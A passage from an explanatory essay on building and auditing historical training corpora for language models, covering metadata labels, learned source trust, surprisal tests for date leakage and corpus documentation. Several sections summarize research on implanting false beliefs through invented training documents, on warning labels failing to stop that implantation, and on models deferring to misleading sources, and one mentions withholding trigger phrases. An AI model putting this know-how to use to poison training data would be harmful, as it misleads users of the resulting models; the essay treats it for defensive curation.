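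The names did affect how the model behaved afterwards. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9 percent when each question followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when it followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A developer might label documents as verified or unverified during training, then put the "verified" label in front of users' questions. But Gao and colleagues tested websites, and nobody knows how well this would work for forgeries.

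Researchers disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference, but Gao and colleagues had found that short topic descriptions worked almost as well as domain names. *Beyond URLs* (2025) suggests that the level of detail explains the conflict. With detailed quality scores in front of the text, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion. Coarse labels in the same position had no noticeable effect, but a coarse quality score placed after the text cut the number needed to 80 billion. If these results carry over to authenticity, putting only "doubtful" in front of a document may help less than a label that states the specific doubt.

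Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated sentences from artificial grammars and labelled some of them with the rules that had produced them. They then gave the models the start of an unlabelled sentence to complete. Given five tokens, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81 percent of the time, and a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two were about equal. The model trained with labels had apparently learned to depend on them and was worse at working out the rules from a short text. People often ask chatbots short questions without labels, so a developer would need to test for this effect.

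Archival labels can also help developers find documents that may be misdated. Beelen and van Strien (2022), in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, trained small models on nineteenth-century British newspapers with the year of publication in front of each passage. Given a sentence with a missing word before "Majesty", a model chose "her" when the label was 1860, in Victoria's reign, and "his" when it was 1810. When they hid the year on a passage about the Crimean War, the model's best guesses were 1854, 1855 and 1856. A developer could run such a model over the whole corpus and inspect documents whose labelled year is far from the predicted one. Wrong labels in the training data would make the predictions less accurate, but scattered errors should matter less than a systematic one, such as dating every volume of a journal to its first year.

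### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A historian who has caught a chronicler in several lies will doubt the chronicler's next story. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether training can produce similar doubt in a language model. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition of an alias began with one of two tags, also random strings, so the model could not know in advance what either tag meant.

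The main experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers. If "xyz" was Cleopatra, for example, the answers said that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag contradicted the answers.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag and all of them correct. This time there were no questions or answers to show which definitions were right.

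Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned more from the source that had been right before, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The difference was small but statistically clear, and the team first noticed it in models with about 1 billion parameters.

In a variation where the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. A respected archive's label would presumably help a planted letter in the same way, much as Kew's reputation gave the forgeries there credibility with human readers.

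This work warrants caution because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used artificial data and have no settled explanation for the effect. One result also fits badly with the idea of learned trust. When they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

Slocum and colleagues found no such preference when they attributed false claims to famous institutions, invented institutions or no source at all. The two results may be compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first gave the model many examples in which a tag predicted whether a statement was right, while Slocum and colleagues relied on what the model had already learned about famous names. If that difference explains the results, a developer who wants a model to use reliability labels will have to include many labelled documents whose accuracy other documents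 in the corpus confirm or contradict.

### Claims marked as false

Labeling a forgery as false may not make it safe to keep in the corpus. Slocum and colleagues tested several warnings on their invented documents. One stated that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer one listed the false parts, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings had little effect, except against absurd claims. The models could identify the documents as false when asked about them directly, but training still implanted the claims.

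One method that did work was to turn the material into conversations, each with a standing instruction that the facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When Slocum and colleagues later removed the instruction, the model did not accept the false claims. They think the training affected only how the model plays a role. Putting the same instruction at the top of an ordinary document was less effective, and the model still accepted some of the claims.

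Experiments by Sutradhar and Roger show that a label can have a strong effect once training has taught a model what it means. Their label marked false statements that the model was to accept. The model's internal activity showed almost no sign that it represented a statement as false when the statement was inside the label, and stronger signs when the same statement appeared in the instructions without the label. A developer of an authenticated corpus would want a label with the opposite meaning, and would have to check that it works on claims the training did not cover.

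*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training a model on a small number of labelled falsehoods so that it learns to reject similar claims. The proposal keeps these examples strictly separate from the text meant to teach the model facts. The paper warns that too few examples have no effect and too many may teach the model to produce misinformation. The results from Slocum and colleagues suggest that labels alone would not protect the model enough, so each false claim should at least come with a task that requires rejecting it.

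Excluding a proven forgery is therefore safer than including it with a warning. If the training data needs to cover the forgery, as with the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a developer can include historians' accounts of how the text was created and leave out unannotated copies.

Models also respond unevenly to labels they see after training, for example when an AI agent reads a source marked as unreliable. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong hints on multiple-choice questions and varied the stated accuracy of the source. As the stated accuracy rose from 20 to 90 percent, the rate at which hints misled Google's Gemma rose from 1.3 to 58.6 percent, while the rate for GPT-5.4 rose only from 7.4 to 9.6 percent. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), versions of Gemma and Qwen moved towards a source's answer even when the question stated that the source was right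 0 percent of the time, which should have ruled that answer out. An agent that checks documents may make the same mistake, so a developer should test how it handles sources of known quality before relying on its verdicts.

### Surprisal and bits per byte

After training, a developer can use the model itself to check the corpus. A model trained only on text from before 1913 should give a low probability to a description of the moon landing. If it gives a high one, later text may have got in. The measure is again surprisal, which Luo and colleagues express in bits per byte:

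bits per byte = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gives to each token of the text in turn, and ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total to bits. In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. Models divide text into tokens differently, so counting per byte makes comparisons between them fair. For example, if the logarithms for a 60-byte sentence add up to −50, its surprisal is 50 / 0.693, or about 72 bits, which is 1.2 bits per byte.

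Luo and colleagues applied this to HISTORY-EVENT, 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave each model a short description of each event with its year, and averaged the scores by decade. The basic version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie's basic version rose from 1.14 to 1.61. A modern Llama model showed no such rise over the same decades.

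This is good evidence that the two corpora contain mostly old text. It cannot rule out some later text, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because a few late volumes would hardly change an average over hundreds of events.

### What recall can reveal

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about individual events. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year and kept only those for which the modern model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could answer correctly, which left 1,744. They then used the same model to grade the answers. On the strict measure, an answer had to give the correct year and some correct information not in the question. The relaxed measure did not require the year.

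The table shows the percentage of events each model recalled, including two smaller historical models, GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM. TypewriterLM's results are from the version with the best strict score.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
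| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No model recalled more than 0.1 percent of later events on the strict measure or 0.9 percent on the relaxed one. A model can fail to recall an event that its training text described, so low recall doesn't prove that the text contained no later material. TimeCapsuleLLM has a perfect score for leakage, but it also gave no fully correct answer about events before its cutoff, so it would probably have scored the same even if its corpus had contained a good deal of later text.

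Dividing the recall after the cutoff by the recall before it gives a rough correction. TypewriterLM recalled one of the 1,168 later events tested, or 0.1 percent. If it recalls 6.2 percent of the events its corpus covers, that one event suggests that the corpus covers about 16 later events, or 1.4 percent of those tested. The relaxed figures give about 3 percent. Both estimates are probably too low, because a corpus is likely to mention a famous event from before the cutoff many times and a leaked event only once or twice, so the leaked event is harder to recall. Chance also has a large effect when so few events are recalled.

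When a model recalls a later event, its answer is more useful than the percentage because the developer can search the corpus for that event. Luo and colleagues found the misdated volumes of long-running series this way.

### Lüshi-1840 and its smaller relatives

Liu designed a more sensitive surprisal test for Lüshi-1840. The test uses the annals of the Qing dynasty, a year-by-year record that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals were not in the training corpus, but many of their sources for the earlier years were. The entries for some years are harder for any model to predict, perhaps because they contain more unusual names. To correct for this, Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprisal by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model with no historical cutoff.

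The result was 0.96 for events from 1645 to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840. The second figure is 1.38 times the first, with a 95 percent interval of 1.33 to 1.44. For four other modern models, the same calculation gave values between 0.99 and 1.01.

Other differences between the models could have contributed to this rise, so Liu trained three smaller models, each with 294 million parameters, with the same design but different corpora. The first corpus left out every book labelled Qing. The second was the corpus of Lüshi-1840. The third was that corpus plus 34.3 million characters, mostly from court records of the five later reigns, which made it 2.7 percent larger.

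The model with the 1840 corpus had a ratio of 1.33, and a second training run gave the same figure. Adding the later records lowered the ratio to 1.16. The surprisal of these two models differed by at most 2 percent in each decade through the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin. The model without Qing books had high surprisal throughout the annals and no clear rise at 1840.

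In an earlier version of the extended corpus, a processing step mistakenly left out the records for 1821 to 1861. The resulting model had 5 to 10 percent higher surprisal on text from the 1820s to 1850s and almost the same surprisal elsewhere. Developers could use this kind of comparison to check whether text they meant to include is missing.

The test measures which sources the corpus covers, not exactly its cutoff date. Lüshi-1840's surprisal relative to Qwen's is lowest for the 1770s, then climbs gradually until the 1820s and faster after that. Liu links the early rise to the court chronicles that make up most of the corpus's Qing material. They stop at 1820 because officials did not compile the next one, covering 1821 to 1850, until 1856.

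The test also detects large bodies of text but not small leaks. The added records were about fifty times as long as the four apparently late books that Liu's audit found in the corpus. Another test missed even the added records. Liu gave the models a person's name and asked them to choose from four options that person's courtesy name, a second name that educated Chinese men used. For people born in 1840 or later, the small models with and without the later records both scored 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The added text seldom mentions courtesy names, so it could not help the model answer.

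Only one of Liu's tests exposed the late material in the first, badly dated corpus. In that test, the model had to continue the list of Qing reign names. The model trained on that corpus ranked the first character of the next reign name as the most likely continuation, while the new model, trained after the re-dating, ranked it 203rd. No test on the new model exposed the late text that the audit had found, so a developer whose model passes every test should still audit the corpus.

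Small models are more useful for deciding what to do with a doubtful group of documents. Each of Liu's models took about four hours to train on one processor. A developer could train one model with the group and one without it, then compare them on the facts or years in question. A clear difference would show that the group matters enough to justify having an expert examine it. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the group doesn't matter, because a larger model might learn more from the same documents.

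### What a corpus record should state

Another researcher can repeat or reverse a decision only if the developer has written down the reasons for it. The record should cover the documents left out as well as those kept, because experts change their minds. For example, a developer who had followed Philippe Lauer's edition of the charters of Charles the Simple would now want to restore the three that Lauer wrongly suspected of being forged.

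The National Archives' entry for its forgeries sets a good example by identifying the six documents that the archive rejected only because they resembled proven forgeries. If somebody later finds a genuine document with the same odd format, readers will know which decisions to reconsider.

The next table lists what a record should contain, using Lüshi-1840 as an example. Liu documented the work unusually well, but two entries still have gaps.

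| Entry | What to state | Lüshi-1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The collection, its version, and how many items the developer considered | 14,934 books from Daizhige and Kanripo |
| Custody | Who could add or change files, and a hash of each file on arrival | Open collections of transcripts, many from modern editions; Liu does not trace who handled each file |
| Tests run | The software and version, what it saw, the thresholds, and any departure from the plan | Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted 9,643 books from brief details; in six of 33 batches it labelled by category |
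| Error rates | False positives and misses, with the sample used to measure them, or a statement that nobody has measured them | Not measured; the 150 books checked by hand came mostly from the riskiest groups and helped shape the rules |
| Decisions | What the developer excluded, cut, labelled or gave less weight, and why | 825 undatable books left out; 2.1 million characters cut; the canons reduced by half in training |
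| Known exceptions | Faults still in the corpus, with the files affected | Late prefaces, notes and at least four possibly late books, all marked in the book list |

The error rates need the most care. Readers should be able to learn, for example, that the classifier wrongly flagged 12 of 3,000 genuine letters and missed 9 of 60 forged ones, and that all the letters were in English and from the 1850s. Someone with a collection of French letters would then know to measure the rates again. Readers learn very little from "We removed forged documents with a classifier."

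A developer may have good reason to keep part of the record private. Publishing every marker and threshold would help a forger, and revealing a trigger phrase could be dangerous while models that respond to it are still in use. The public version can state that such details exist and give a hash of the file that contains them. If the developer later shows that file to an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to verify that nobody has changed the file since the hash was published.
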